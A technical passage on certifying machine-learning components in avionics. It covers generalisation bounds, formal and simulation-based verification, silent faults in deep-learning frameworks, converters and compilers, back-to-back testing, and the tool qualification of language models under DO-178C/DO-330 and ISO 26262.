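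PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the single set of weights with a cloud of them, consisting of the trained weights plus random noise. Engineers choose a reference cloud before training, often around the starting weights, and calculate how far training has moved the cloud. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

gap ≤ √( (KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

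A network that still works when its weights are noisy can have a wider cloud, so moving its weights the same distance adds less to KL. This helps a great deal, but the additions accumulate over many weights. Moving one weight by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation adds only 0.005 to KL, but moving 25 million weights that far adds 125,000. With one million images, the bound is then 25 percentage points. Another difficulty is that the guarantee is for a model that draws fresh noise for every image, whereas aviation engineers want the same input to give the same output.

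### What MLEAP found

EASA's research project on approving machine learning was meant to find out which of these bounds an applicant could use in practice. According to a presentation by EASA (2024), the project ran for two years with a budget of almost €1.5 million. The contractors were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis.

In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues reviewed the existing methods, tried some of them on small public data sets and then applied them to three aviation tasks. The first was to transcribe air traffic controllers' speech, including speech with French and Chinese accents. The second was to find dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. The third was collision avoidance for drones with ACAS Xu, in which neural networks reproduce the contents of large lookup tables.

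Some bounds were precise enough to give confidence that the performance of moderately sized networks on the test data would carry over to unseen inputs, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. The bounds also behaved differently across network architectures, so a bound that works well on one project may fail on another.

Choosing a model by its bound can favour networks that generalise worse. Norm-based measures estimate a network's complexity from the size of its weights, and a lower value is supposed to mean better generalisation. For some of these measures, however, networks with lower values tended to generalise worse.

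Galibert and colleagues conclude that bounds depend on assumptions about data quality and need support from other analyses. They suggest statistical hypothesis tests, simulations of different scenarios and conformal prediction, which attaches a margin of error to individual outputs. They also question what a target such as 95 per cent accuracy means, because nobody knows in advance how the 5 per cent of errors will be distributed. For example, an inspection system could reach 95 per cent by missing one in 20 dents and one in 20 lightning strikes, or by finding every dent but missing most of the lightning strikes.

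For now, EASA refers applicants back to held-out tests, whose bounds do not depend on the complexity of the model. These tests need a large test set in addition to the training set, and this requirement is hard to avoid. EASA's advice is right because the other bounds are far from useful for image networks.

### Proving an error limit region by region

When a learned component takes only a few numbers as input, each within a known range, engineers can try to prove a limit on its error for every possible input. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents such a method from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace and demonstrates it on a neural network that performs an avionics function.

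The method divides the input space into regions and sets a maximum permitted error. For each region, a solver tries to prove that the network's error stays below this maximum at every point. The solver uses abstract interpretation, which takes a whole range of inputs at once and calculates a range certain to contain all the network's outputs. This range may be wider than the true one, so a proof can fail even if the network is accurate. Where a proof fails, the method samples or generates more data and divides the region into smaller ones, using heuristics to keep the amount of new data low.

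A simplified example shows why smaller regions help. Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's braking distance from its speed, and the permitted error is 1.5 m. In the region from 10 to 11 m/s, someone has calculated the correct distance at 10.5 m/s, and the network is 0.2 m off at that point. The solver shows that the network's output varies by at most 0.9 m on either side of that point. The correct distance also varies by up to 0.9 m, because the aircraft slows at 6 m/s² and the laws of motion fix the rest. The error anywhere in the region is then at most

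0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.0 m

which is too much. Split the region in two, calculate the correct distance in the middle of each half, and suppose that the network is again 0.2 m off. Both variations shrink to at most 0.5 m, and the limit becomes 1.2 m, so the proof succeeds.

The argument requires knowing how fast the correct answer can change between the sampled points. Engineers know this or can work it out for a braking distance or a collision avoidance table. No comparable rule exists for photographs, because nobody can say how many pixels have to change before a sign is no longer there.

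Verification takes a long time mainly because there are so many regions to check. Dividing each input into 100 parts gives 100 regions for one input and ten billion for five. VerticalCAS, the experimental collision avoidance system in Stefani and colleagues' study, has only four numerical inputs but 6.1 million combinations. At one second per proof, checking them would take 71 days on a single processor, although many processors could share the work and easy areas need fewer regions. Durand and colleagues reject formal verification for their detector because the tools are slow and limited to small, simple networks.

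For a network that replaces a lookup table, a computer can also generate any amount of test data with correct answers. An ordinary computer could probably run a small network on three billion random inputs within a day. The proof is therefore more useful for limiting the worst-case error than for showing that the average error is low. Random tests can miss a tiny region where the network is badly wrong, whereas a proof that covers the whole input space cannot, provided that the solver works correctly. The proven limit also needs no confidence level and remains valid if some inputs become more frequent in service.

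### Looking for failures in simulation

The runway detector is too large for such proofs, and Xwing does not want to fly as many as 30,000 successful approaches. Durand and colleagues therefore use Bayesian safety validation, an algorithm that Moss had developed with other colleagues. The algorithm treats the detector as a black box and varies the conditions of the approach instead of individual pixels.

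Engineers first describe the operating conditions with a few parameters and state how likely each value is. The algorithm picks one combination, a simulator draws the corresponding image, and the detector either finds the runway or misses it. From the results so far, the algorithm fits a surrogate, a simple statistical model that predicts success or failure for conditions it has not tried. It uses the surrogate to choose the next combination, concentrating on places where a result would be informative, such as the boundary between success and failure. At the end, the surrogate supplies the overall failure probability,

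P(fail) = ∫ s(c) · p(c) dc

where s(c) is the predicted chance of failure in conditions c, and p(c) is how often those conditions occur.

The published example has two parameters: the approach angle, which is usually close to 3 degrees, and the distance to the runway, which ranges from 0 to 4 nautical miles. The detector is at DAL C and must not fail more than once in 10,000 approaches. After 33 simulated images, the estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the limit. Durand and colleagues stopped the algorithm early to show what an applicant could do after a bad result.

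One option is to switch the detector on only within two miles of the runway, which would bring it within the limit, according to the paper. About 18 per cent of the conditions in the example lie beyond that distance. Another option is to improve the model in the regions where it fails. The applicant should also repeat some of the simulated cases in real flights to validate the simulator.

The surrogate makes this impressive saving possible, since 33 random trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 9 per cent. The claim of 10⁻⁴ depends on the assumption that the detector behaves much the same in similar conditions. This is plausible for distance, because a runway shrinks gradually in the picture as the aircraft moves away, but less so for a reflection on wet concrete that appears only at one angle. A longer run with more parameters would strengthen the claim,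 though each added parameter also creates more room for isolated failures.

Correlated errors matter here too, because the limit applies to a whole approach, whereas each simulated case is a single image at one distance.

EASA wants test data to come from the real world where possible, with synthetic data as a supplement, for instance at the edge of the flight envelope. Under that guidance, engineers can use a simulation-based estimate to guide flight tests and support their results, but probably not to replace the tests. Durand and colleagues report that Xwing was using the approach to supplement its certification work with the FAA.

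### Fog that is missing from the data

Suppose that fog makes up 2 per cent of operations but does not appear in the test data. The model gives a wrong output for 20 per cent of foggy images and 0.1 per cent of all others. The test will report an error rate of about 0.1 per cent. The real rate is

0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.498%

or about five times as high. More test images of the same kind would not help. With three billion of them the team would know the figure of 0.1 per cent to many decimal places, and it would still be wrong about the aircraft.

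The learning-theory bounds fail in the same way, because they assume that the training data and the operational inputs come from the same distribution. Bayesian safety validation can find the problem only if the parameters include visibility and the simulator models fog realistically. For a component with numerical inputs, a formal proof covers every input within the stated ranges, but it does not protect against values outside those ranges or an error in the reference function.

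A change in how often known conditions occur is much easier to handle. The earlier model misses 10 per cent of signs in fog and 0.5 per cent otherwise. If its aircraft move to an airport that has fog 20 per cent of the time, the overall miss rate rises from 0.69 to 2.4 per cent. The team can calculate this without new tests if it measured the miss rate in each condition separately. With the surrogate from a simulation study, the team can do the same recalculation using a new p(c).

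For conditions that nobody has tested, the safe assumption is that the model always fails. If q is the share of operations in untested conditions and r_t is the error rate in tested ones, then

r ≤ (1 − q) · r_t + q

With 2 per cent fog, this gives about 2.1 per cent. To claim 10⁻⁵ with this argument, an applicant has to show that q is below 10⁻⁵, meaning that untested conditions are rarer than the failures the safety target permits. Cima and colleagues likewise hold that any guarantee on unseen data requires operational inputs to match the intended distribution.

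Recordings from ordinary flights can provide evidence about q without labels, because the team only has to check whether the conditions were among those it tested. The 3/m rule applies again, so 300,000 independent recordings without an untested condition would support q below 10⁻⁵. However, someone has to recognise an untested condition, which is easy with fog but might not be with a new type of LED lighting around the sign.

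### The evidence EASA asks for

Two objectives in the 2024 guidance deal with bounds. Under LM-04, the applicant provides the bounds while preparing for training. Under LM-14, the applicant verifies them on the test set after training and records the evidence that they are valid. Neither objective prescribes a value for ε or δ. The table shows what an applicant might submit for the runway-sign reader and includes two related objectives on performance.

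| Objective | What it asks for | Possible evidence for the sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Quantifiable generalisation bounds | The claimed gap and confidence level, the method behind them, the assumed mix of conditions and the planned number of independent approaches |
| LM-09 | Performance of the trained model on the test set, reported back to the safety assessment | The miss rate per sign for each condition, the weighted total and an analysis of the failures |
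| LM-14 | Verification of the bounds on the test set | The training and test miss rates with their margins, and a record of every use of the test set |
| IMP-08 | Performance of the converted model on the test set | Results for the same approaches with the version that will fly |

Suppose the applicant claims before training that the gap will be at most three percentage points, and the trained model then misses 3 per cent of the training images and 4.5 per cent of 18,445 independent test images. With 95 per cent confidence, its true miss rate is at most 5.5 per cent, so the gap is at most 2.5 points and the claim holds.

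The two objectives make most sense when the first bound comes from learning theory and the test set then provides an independent check. If the applicant follows EASA's advice and obtains the bound from the test set, verification under LM-14 adds little, because both objectives rest on the same images. An authority could still use LM-14 to ask, for example, for a second test on approaches recorded later or at other airports, which would check the assumption that the first set was representative. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, suggests that regulators ask applicants how they verified generalisation and whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions.

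A bound from the test set applies only to the exact model the team tested, so IMP-08 calls for repeating the test after conversion.

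## Checking the software that trains, converts and compiles the model

The runway-sign reader's model passes through several large programs before it reaches the aircraft. A training framework, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, computes the weights. A converter then writes the model in an exchange format, most often ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which describes a network as a graph of standard operators such as addition and convolution. A deep-learning compiler rewrites the graph to make it faster and generates code for the target computer. A silent fault in one of these programs, where the program finishes normally but produces wrong output, is more dangerous than a crash, which engineers notice at once.

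### Silent faults in training frameworks

A TensorFlow user trained a small model to 100 per cent accuracy, saved it, loaded it again and measured 50 per cent, with no error message. In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) collected 77 silent bugs from 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, TensorFlow's high-level programming interface. They counted only reproducible bugs that the developers had fixed, so the total doesn't measure how common such bugs are. Some were harmless, and 15 only displayed misleading information. Another 23 caused wrong calculations, and 13 of those changed the model's results completely.

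Another user set the learning rate η to zero partway through training. Under the rule w_new = w − η · dL/dw, the weight should then have stopped changing, but it didn't. A test that performs one update with a fixed η and checks the new weight would miss this fault, which appears only when η changes between steps. In a third case, Keras averaged the loss over batches without allowing for a smaller last batch. With an average loss of 10 on a batch of two examples and a loss of 9 on a final batch of one, it reported 9.5 instead of 9.67. This didn't affect the weights, but a team that used the same function to evaluate its model would get a slightly wrong result.

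The harm a fault does depends largely on when it occurs. If it corrupts the weights before the final test, the team sees a poor score. If it occurs when somebody saves or converts the tested model, the team still has a good score, but that score was measured before the fault. Teams should therefore test the model after reloading it from the file they intend to convert.

They would also like to find framework faults early, since training is expensive. *TTrace* (2025), which deals with training spread over many processors, reports that a faulty program can produce loss curves similar to those of a correct one, so watching the loss fall is not enough. *torchtest2* (2026) describes several tools that look inside the training process. One of them, TrainCheck, records correct training runs, infers rules that always hold for their variables, and checks new runs against those rules. It caught 18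 of 20 real silent errors within one training step. The torchtest2 tool needs only a model and a single batch, with no earlier run. It checks, among other things, whether the parameters update and whether one example's output wrongly depends on the others in the batch.

### Converters

Converting a model to ONNX requires translating its operators, because frameworks and ONNX divide the work differently. PyTorch, for instance, has one function that returns both the largest value in a row and its position. In ONNX this takes two operators, and the converter has to connect them correctly.

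*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 failures, half from PyTorch's ONNX converter and half from TensorFlow's. The converters crashed in 112 cases and produced a wrong model in 65. About three quarters of the failures occurred while the converters were replacing the framework's operators with ONNX ones. Crashes came mostly from incompatible software versions and from type problems, such as an operator receiving integers when it expects decimals. Type problems also caused 30 of the 65 wrong models, and errors in the converters' algorithms caused another 13.

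The same group then converted models and compared their outputs before and after. Of 1,605 real models from a public repository, 20 (about 1 per cent) behaved differently after conversion, compared with 320 of 3,544 randomly generated models (9 per cent). Converters seem to handle ordinary networks fairly well and to fail more often on unusual sequences of operators. The figure for real models may be too low, because the group tested them on sample inputs supplied by their owners but tested each random model on 100 inputs.

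### Fuzzing the compilers

Researchers search for compiler bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs. For a deep-learning compiler, each input is a whole network. *NNSmith* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2022) generates random networks whose operators fit together, compiles them, and compares the results with those of a reference implementation. The weights and inputs also have to be chosen carefully, because with PyTorch's default weights, 57 per cent of the generated networks with 20 operators produced infinities or undefined values at some point, which makes a comparison meaningless.

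NNSmith found 72 new bugs, of which 55 caused crashes and 17 changed the output. In one silent bug, the compiler TVM simplified

⌊(x mod y) / i⌋ · i mod z

to (x mod y) mod z. It cancelled the division by i against the multiplication, which is wrong because the division discards the remainder. With x = 7, y = 10, i = 4 and z = 10, the original expression gives 4 and the simplified one gives 7.

Whether a fault is silent can also depend on which tool processes the model next. PyTorch's converter sometimes wrote an operator with a number type that the chosen version of ONNX did not allow. Most compilers rejected the file, but Nvidia's TensorRT could accept it and produce a model with wrong outputs.

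Later fuzzers have kept finding bugs in the same compilers. OATest, the tool in *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025), found 56 bugs in two weeks, 40 in TVM and 16 in Microsoft's ONNX Runtime. Developers confirmed 42, of which 33 were in the code that makes models faster. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents Reprise, a fuzzer that avoids networks likely to trigger a bug it has already found. It found 25 new bugs, including ten silent ones. In one of these, PyTorch's compiler replaced a sum of probabilities with exactly 1. The sum is mathematically 1, but rounding errors can make the computed value slightly lower. If the next operator then rounds down, the original model outputs 0 and the compiled one outputs 1.

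Fuzzers miss many silent bugs, however. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, collected 116 silent bugs in PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile. They ran five existing fuzzers on versions containing 77 of these bugs, and together the fuzzers found 26. The most common type, with 25 of the 116 bugs, involved operations that overwrite data in memory. If two variables refer to the same memory, a change made through one should appear in the other, but in the compiled code it often did not. Li and colleagues used the bug patterns they identified to build AlignGuard, which found another 23 silent bugs. The PyTorch developers confirmed all 23 and marked 14 as high priority.

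The proportion of silent faults varies between studies:

| Source | Software | Faults | Crashes | Silent wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jajal and colleagues | Two ONNX converters | 200 | 112 | 65 |
| Liu and colleagues | Three compilers and PyTorch's ONNX converter | 72 | 55 | 17 |
| Li and colleagues | torch.compile, high-priority reports only | 138 | 58 | 57 |
| Feng and colleagues | Three compilers | 25 | 15 | 10 |

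The silent share lies between 24 and 41 per cent. The true share is probably higher, because silent faults often go unnoticed.

These numbers make it hard to argue that any of the compilers is free of bugs. Reprise exercised only 21 per cent of the branches in TVM's code, 15 per cent in ONNX Runtime's and under 4 per cent in PyTorch's, although some of the remaining branches have nothing to do with compiling. But an applicant only needs to show that the compiler translated one particular network correctly, which is much easier to check than the whole compiler.

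### A format with exact semantics

To tell whether a converter made a mistake, a reviewer must know exactly what each operator should compute. For example, suppose a network resizes a row of four pixels, with brightness values 0, 10, 20 and 30, to two pixels. If the tool lines up the outermost pixels of both rows, the result is 0 and 30. If it treats each pixel as a small area and samples at the centres of the new, larger areas, the result is 5 and 25. Both methods are common. If one program uses the first method and the next uses the second, the model receives a different image from the one it learned on.

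ONNX lets the file specify which method to use, but the standard is large and changing. Jajal and colleagues report that by 2023 it had gone through 18 versions of its operator set, with 149 additions and 217 changes to existing operators. They expected larger updates to cause more converter failures but found only a weak correlation.

A working group in the ONNX community has been drawing up a safety-related profile of the standard. The profile is a restricted set of operators, each defined precisely, including in special cases, and it excludes features that leave room for interpretation. This would help with tool qualification under DO-330, because "produce an ONNX model equivalent to the original" is a testable requirement only if the ONNX model has a single meaning. The profile does not find bugs, and a converter can still violate its definitions.

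### Code that a reviewer can follow

Most of the confirmed OATest bugs were in optimisations, so one way to avoid such faults is to optimise less. ACETONE, a research tool from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, generates plain C code from a trained network. A layer that combines n inputs into one value can become a short loop that computes

z = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + wₙ·xₙ + b

and a reviewer can compare this loop with the definition of the layer. The number of repetitions is fixed, which also makes it easier to calculate the longest possible running time. The code will usually be slower than the output of an optimising compiler, and a large image network may then need a faster computer.

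Perotto and colleagues, in their analysis of the French platform AIDGE, object to the usual frameworks because separate modules, often proprietary or opaque, put the model on the target hardware. They set out four properties for AIDGE:

- Every operation is deterministic, with all random starting values recorded.
- Each layer keeps the same identifier from the trained model to the source code.
- The project records every step and its parameters so that others can repeat it.
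- Every model and operation has a formal description.

The list comes from a preliminary analysis of what certification would require, and no authority had accepted the platform on that basis.

Determinism helps engineers investigate a fault because they can reproduce it, but a deterministic converter with a bug makes the same mistake every time. Traceability between layers helps show that the converter left nothing out, but the weights still do not trace to any requirement.

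The C compiler can introduce errors even when the source code is simple. Li and colleagues describe faults in which torch.compile called the C compiler with a setting that permits unsafe mathematical shortcuts, so the compiled code rounded differently from the original model. The applicant should control such settings and test the compiled program as well as review the source code.

### Comparing the executable with the trained model

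Back-to-back testing means running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) ask for separate evidence on the trained model and on its executable equivalent, as EASA does. A back-to-back test of the model and the executable connects these two sets of evidence.

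The difficult part is deciding how much difference to accept. Computers round after almost every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Jajal and colleagues give the limit as 10⁻⁷ in PyTorch's own checking tool and 10⁻³ in NNSmith. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so the stricter limit allows no difference for outputs of that size. *TTrace* derives its limit from a mathematical bound on the rounding errors that can build up in a network. This is better than choosing a round number, but *TTrace* applies it to training, not conversion.

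A more useful approach for a classifier is to ask when a difference would change the decision. Suppose the network gives each type of sign a score and picks the highest, and conversion changes every score by at most 0.02. In the worst case the leading score falls by 0.02 and the runner-up rises by 0.02, so the gap between them shrinks by 0.04. The converted model can therefore choose a different sign only if the original gap was less than 0.04:

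| | Original scores | Worst case after conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.50 and 0.47 | 0.48 and 0.49 | The choice changes |
| Image 2 | 0.50 and 0.45 | 0.48 and 0.47 | The choice stays the same |

Engineers need to inspect only the images with a gap below 0.04. If 1 per cent of 18,445 test images fall into that group, they have 184 to inspect. The calculation also limits the converted model's error rate to at most r + q, where r is the original model's error rate and q is the share of inputs with a gap below 0.04. If q is 1 per cent, a model that misses 4.5 per cent of signs before conversion would miss no more than 5.5 per cent afterwards. The real increase is likely to be smaller, since some changed choices will correct an earlier mistake. The team can estimate q in service from ordinary flight recordings without labelling them.

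A sign detector's acceptance threshold also needs checking. If the detector reports a sign only when the score is at least 0.5, every image with an original score between 0.48 and 0.52 needs to be inspected.

All this depends on where the limit of 0.02 comes from. If it comes from a mathematical analysis of the conversion, it holds for every input that the analysis covers. If it is the largest difference found in a test of 18,445 independent images, the 3/m rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the difference exceeds 0.02 on fewer than about one image in 6,100. On some of those images, it could be far larger than 0.02.

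Deliberate changes to the model complicate the comparison. To save memory and time, engineers often quantise the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 32. If the weights range from −1 to 1, 8 bits provide 256 values about 0.008 apart, so rounding can shift a weight by up to 0.004. The outputs then differ visibly even when every tool works properly, so a small bug can go unnoticed. It helps to convert the model at full precision first, compare its outputs with the original's under a tight limit, and then quantise it and measure the effect of that step alone.

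Some compiler bugs appear only after several runs or on particular inputs. In one torch.compile bug, a model should have output 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in six successive runs, but the compiled version output 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 because it reused an old version of the graph. Comparing only the first run would have missed the bug. All 23 bugs in low-level code generation needed only one operator, but they also needed particular inputs, such as very large values or an unusual parameter. A good back-to-back test therefore runs long sequences on the target computer and includes extreme inputs as well as ordinary images.

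### A second compiler

Engineers can also compile the same model with two different compilers and compare the results. This would often have exposed the invalid number type from PyTorch's converter, because most compilers reject the file that TensorRT accepted. It also helps when the reference may be wrong, for instance because of a bug in one of the training framework's operators.

The two compilers must not share the component that contains the fault. If both start from the same ONNX file and the converter that produced it swapped two colour channels, both compiled versions will give the same wrong answer. At least one route should start from the trained model and bypass the converter. A simple generator such as ACETONE would suit this role well, even on a project that needs optimised code in flight, because the reference version can run slowly.

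### Verifiers that give wrong verdicts

A neural-network verifier, which proves properties for whole ranges of inputs, is another large program that can have bugs. When it reports that a property is false, it can supply a counterexample, and engineers can check the result by running the network on that input. They have no comparable test for a report that the property is true.

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, an annual contest between verifiers, finds errors by comparing their results. If one verifier reports that a property holds and another produces a valid counterexample, the first is wrong and loses many times the points that a correct answer earns. The competition has found wrong results in several editions. But it can't detect an error this way if every verifier misses the counterexample, which is most likely on the hardest problems.

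Soundness benchmarks address this by using networks with known counterexamples. Their designers train a network to give a wrong output at a chosen point while making the error hard to find by the usual search methods. The property being checked is therefore false, so any verifier that reports it as proved must be wrong. Such benchmarks have exposed bugs in well-established verifiers.

Floating-point arithmetic can invalidate a proof even if the verifier's logic is flawless. Many verifiers treat the network as a formula over exact real numbers, but the aircraft's computer rounds. Suppose part of a network computes

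(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

for x between 1 and 3. In exact arithmetic the result is x, so a verifier can correctly prove that it is at least 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. The addition rounds back to 100,000,000 and the result is 0. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case, but smaller rounding errors occur in every layer.

Rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic can also invalidate its proofs. If the largest possible output is 0.5000001 but the verifier calculates it as 0.4999999, it will wrongly conclude that the output stays below 0.5. Carefully designed verifiers avoid this by always rounding upper limits up and lower limits down.

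Engineers can allow for the rounding on the aircraft by proving a stronger property than they need. In the earlier example, they could prove that the correct sign leads by more than 0.04 throughout the range, not just that it leads. The executable will then make the same choice, provided that the limit of 0.02 holds for every input in the range. A limit observed only in tests is not enough, because the result would then be a statistical claim instead of a proof.

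### Proofs that a small program can check

The model checker Kind 2 can output a certificate for a simpler program to check, and some neural network verifiers, such as the research tool Marabou, can output their proofs in the same way. Many networks consist of weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The verifier considers these two cases separately for each ReLU. For each combination of cases, the network is a set of linear equations and inequalities.

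Take a tiny network with one ReLU and an input x between 0 and 1:

h = ReLU(2x − 1)
y = x − h

The claim is that y always stays below 0.6. To prove it, the verifier assumes that y is at least 0.6 and looks for a contradiction in each case:

| | ReLU is off | ReLU is on |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for the case | 2x − 1 ≤ 0 | 1 − 2x ≤ 0 |
| Output | y = x | y = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x |
| Assumption that y ≥ 0.6 | 0.6 − x ≤ 0 | x − 0.4 ≤ 0 |
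| Half the condition plus the assumption | 0.1 ≤ 0 | 0.1 ≤ 0 |

Both cases end in the false statement that 0.1 is at most 0, so y can never reach 0.6. The certificate only needs to list the cases and the multipliers, which here are one half and one. The verifier may have used elaborate methods to find them, but the checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility, that the inequalities come from the network, and that multiplying and adding them gives a contradiction. It can use exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors in the check.

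This greatly reduces the work of qualification under DO-330. The applicant qualifies only the checker, at TQL-5 or TQL-4 depending on the credit claimed. TQL-4 also requires a description of the tool, which is manageable for a short program that adds fractions but would be much harder to supply for a verifier that relies on years of other people's research code. The applicant can also replace the verifier with a newer version without repeating the qualification. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so even a language model could write the proof.

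Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so 20 of them can produce about a million, and the certificate grows with the number of cases. The approach therefore suits the small networks that verifiers can already handle and does not make proofs for large image detectors more feasible. The checker also has to read the right network and the right property, so it should not share a file reader with the verifier. A proof in exact fractions applies to the network's mathematical definition, so the margin for rounding on the aircraft is still necessary.

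In principle, a compiler could justify each optimisation in the same way, and a small checker could confirm every step. The checker's rules would have to match the computer's arithmetic, because rules for exact numbers would have allowed the PyTorch bug in which the compiler replaced a sum of probabilities with 1. For now, a thorough back-to-back test is the more practical way to check the translation of a large network.

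## Using language models and other learned tools in development

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and it writes by adding one at a time. Vendors have started to build such models into tools for certified software. VectorCAST 2026, a commercial test tool, generates unit tests directly from requirements, according to eeNews Europe's *VectorCAST 2026 adds AI-driven test creation for safety-critical software*. Such a tool can be wrong about a document it has never seen, just as the sign reader can be wrong about a new photograph.

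### Four uses under two standards

A team working on the runway-sign alert could use a language model to write code, write tests, review requirements, or judge whether a test passed. The table shows how each use would be classified if engineers relied on the output without checking it. The TD ratings are illustrative.

| Use | DO-178C and DO-330 | ISO 26262 | What would make qualification unnecessary |
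|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Criterion 1: TQL-1 at DAL A, TQL-3 at DAL C | TI2, TD3, TCL3 | The reviews and tests that the standard requires for any code |
| Writing tests | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | TI2, TD3, TCL3 | A review of every test against its requirement |
| Reviewing requirements | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | TI2, TD3, TCL3 | A full human review of the same requirements |
| Judging test results | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | TI2, TD3, TCL3 | A separate comparison of every result with the expected one |

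If the applicant also drops other work because of the tool's findings, criterion 2 applies in the last three rows, and the level rises to TQL-4 at DAL A or B.

A tool that writes code faces the strictest qualification level but is also the easiest to exempt. DO-178C requires the same reviews and tests whoever wrote the code, so a team that completes all of them is not relying on the tool. EASA takes the same view in its 2026 conference paper. A tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs, but if they rely on it without doing so, it needs a level that matches the risk. Under ISO 26262, the same checks can justify TD1 and therefore TCL1. Validas' *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications* describes TCL1 as an instruction to distrust the tool and verify everything it produces, which can cost more than qualifying it. Conventional tools can do part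 of the checking. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* examines whether generated code complies with MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical systems, and an ordinary coding-standard checker can enforce many such rules.

Generated tests need careful review because they can look correct without checking the code's behavior. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives the example of a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The generated test calls the function with a reading of 1,000 and compares the result with an expected value that it gets by calling the same function, so it passes whatever the function computes. Structural coverage does not expose the problem, because the test does execute the code.

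A reviewer who works out the right temperature by hand would notice. Engineers can also plant a fault in the function, for instance by changing a constant, and see whether any test fails. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (Lalchandani, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) applies this method in a framework that uses Boeing AI. Fine-tuned language models write requirements, and the framework derives test cases from them. The team then injects single faults into sample models and checks whether the tests detect them. This method is good at finding tests that cannot fail but poor at finding wrong requirements, because tests derived from a wrong requirement check for the wrong behaviour.

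An error missed in a requirements review is hard to find later because the code and the tests both follow the requirements. Suppose a requirement says that the alert must work from 8.5 m when the author meant 85 m, and the language model reviewing it reports no problems. The programmer implements 8.5 m and the tests expect 8.5 m, so the tests pass. Engineers can avoid qualifying the review tool only by repeating its search themselves, which is all the work it was supposed to save.

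A tool that judges test results can hide errors in the same way. An engineer will investigate if it wrongly reports a failure, but probably nobody will check if it wrongly reports a pass. A short conventional program can compare numerical results and is easy to qualify. A language model is appealing mainly when the expected result is hard to express as a number, such as whether a warning on a display is legible, but its mistakes are also hard to define in those cases.

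### What blocks qualification

TQL-5 looks achievable for a language model because the user may treat the tool as a black box, but the first difficulty is testing the tool against its operational requirements. For a coding-standard checker, a tester can write a violation of each rule. "Report every ambiguous requirement" has no such list of rules, and two experienced engineers will disagree about whether some requirements are ambiguous.

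The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces unchanged, identifies the lack of a specification in advance as a problem for verifying AI systems in general. An applicant could narrow the task until it is testable, for example to "report any quantity without a unit", but an ordinary program could probably do that job and would be much easier to qualify.

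TR 5469 also lists limited test coverage. A language model accepts any text, so 500 tests can only sample its practically unlimited inputs. A conventional checker can also be given endlessly many programs, but it applies the same written rule to each one, so a tester has some reason to generalise from a few cases. With a language model, rewording a sentence may change the answer.

Many language models run on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can replace the model at any time. If it does, the team's test results are for a model it no longer uses. A team can avoid this by keeping its own copy of a model with fixed weights, but it must then repeat the tests if it wants later improvements.

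Training data is another obstacle. In *AI-Based Tooling*, a talk at a workshop of the Linux safety project ELISA, Charrier (2026) lists how the AI was trained among his concerns. This matters partly because public test documents may have been in the training data, in which case a good score partly measures memory, as with the near-identical frames from one taxi run. Also, a model that writes code and a model that reviews it may have learned from the same text, so they may overlook the same mistakes.

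These obstacles also rule out most of the four qualification methods in ISO 26262:

- **Confidence from earlier use** needs a stable version and a comparable use, which a frequently updated general-purpose model rarely offers.
- **Evaluating the development process** needs access to the supplier's data and records.
- **Developing the tool to a safety standard** would have to start with the supplier, long before any car or aircraft project selects the model.
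- **Validation** is feasible, because the user can run tests without the supplier's help.

itemis' *Tool Qualification* reports that the preferred methods for high classifications are validation and development to a safety standard. Of the two, validation is the realistic route for learned tools, but its value depends on how much a sample of tests can prove.

### Repeatability and correctness

DO-178B allowed only deterministic tools to be qualified. The FAA's Order 8110.49 of 2003 interpreted this rule less strictly for tools that do not affect the final executable program. Such a tool could count as deterministic even if its output varied, provided the applicant showed that every possible variation was correct. A language model does not meet even this looser requirement, because nobody can show that all its possible answers are correct.

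Under DO-330, the evidence for qualifying a tool still comes largely from tests against the tool's requirements, and a passed test is weak evidence if the tool may later answer the same input differently. Charrier regards AI results as probabilistic and therefore a poor fit for the determinism and predictability expected for qualification.

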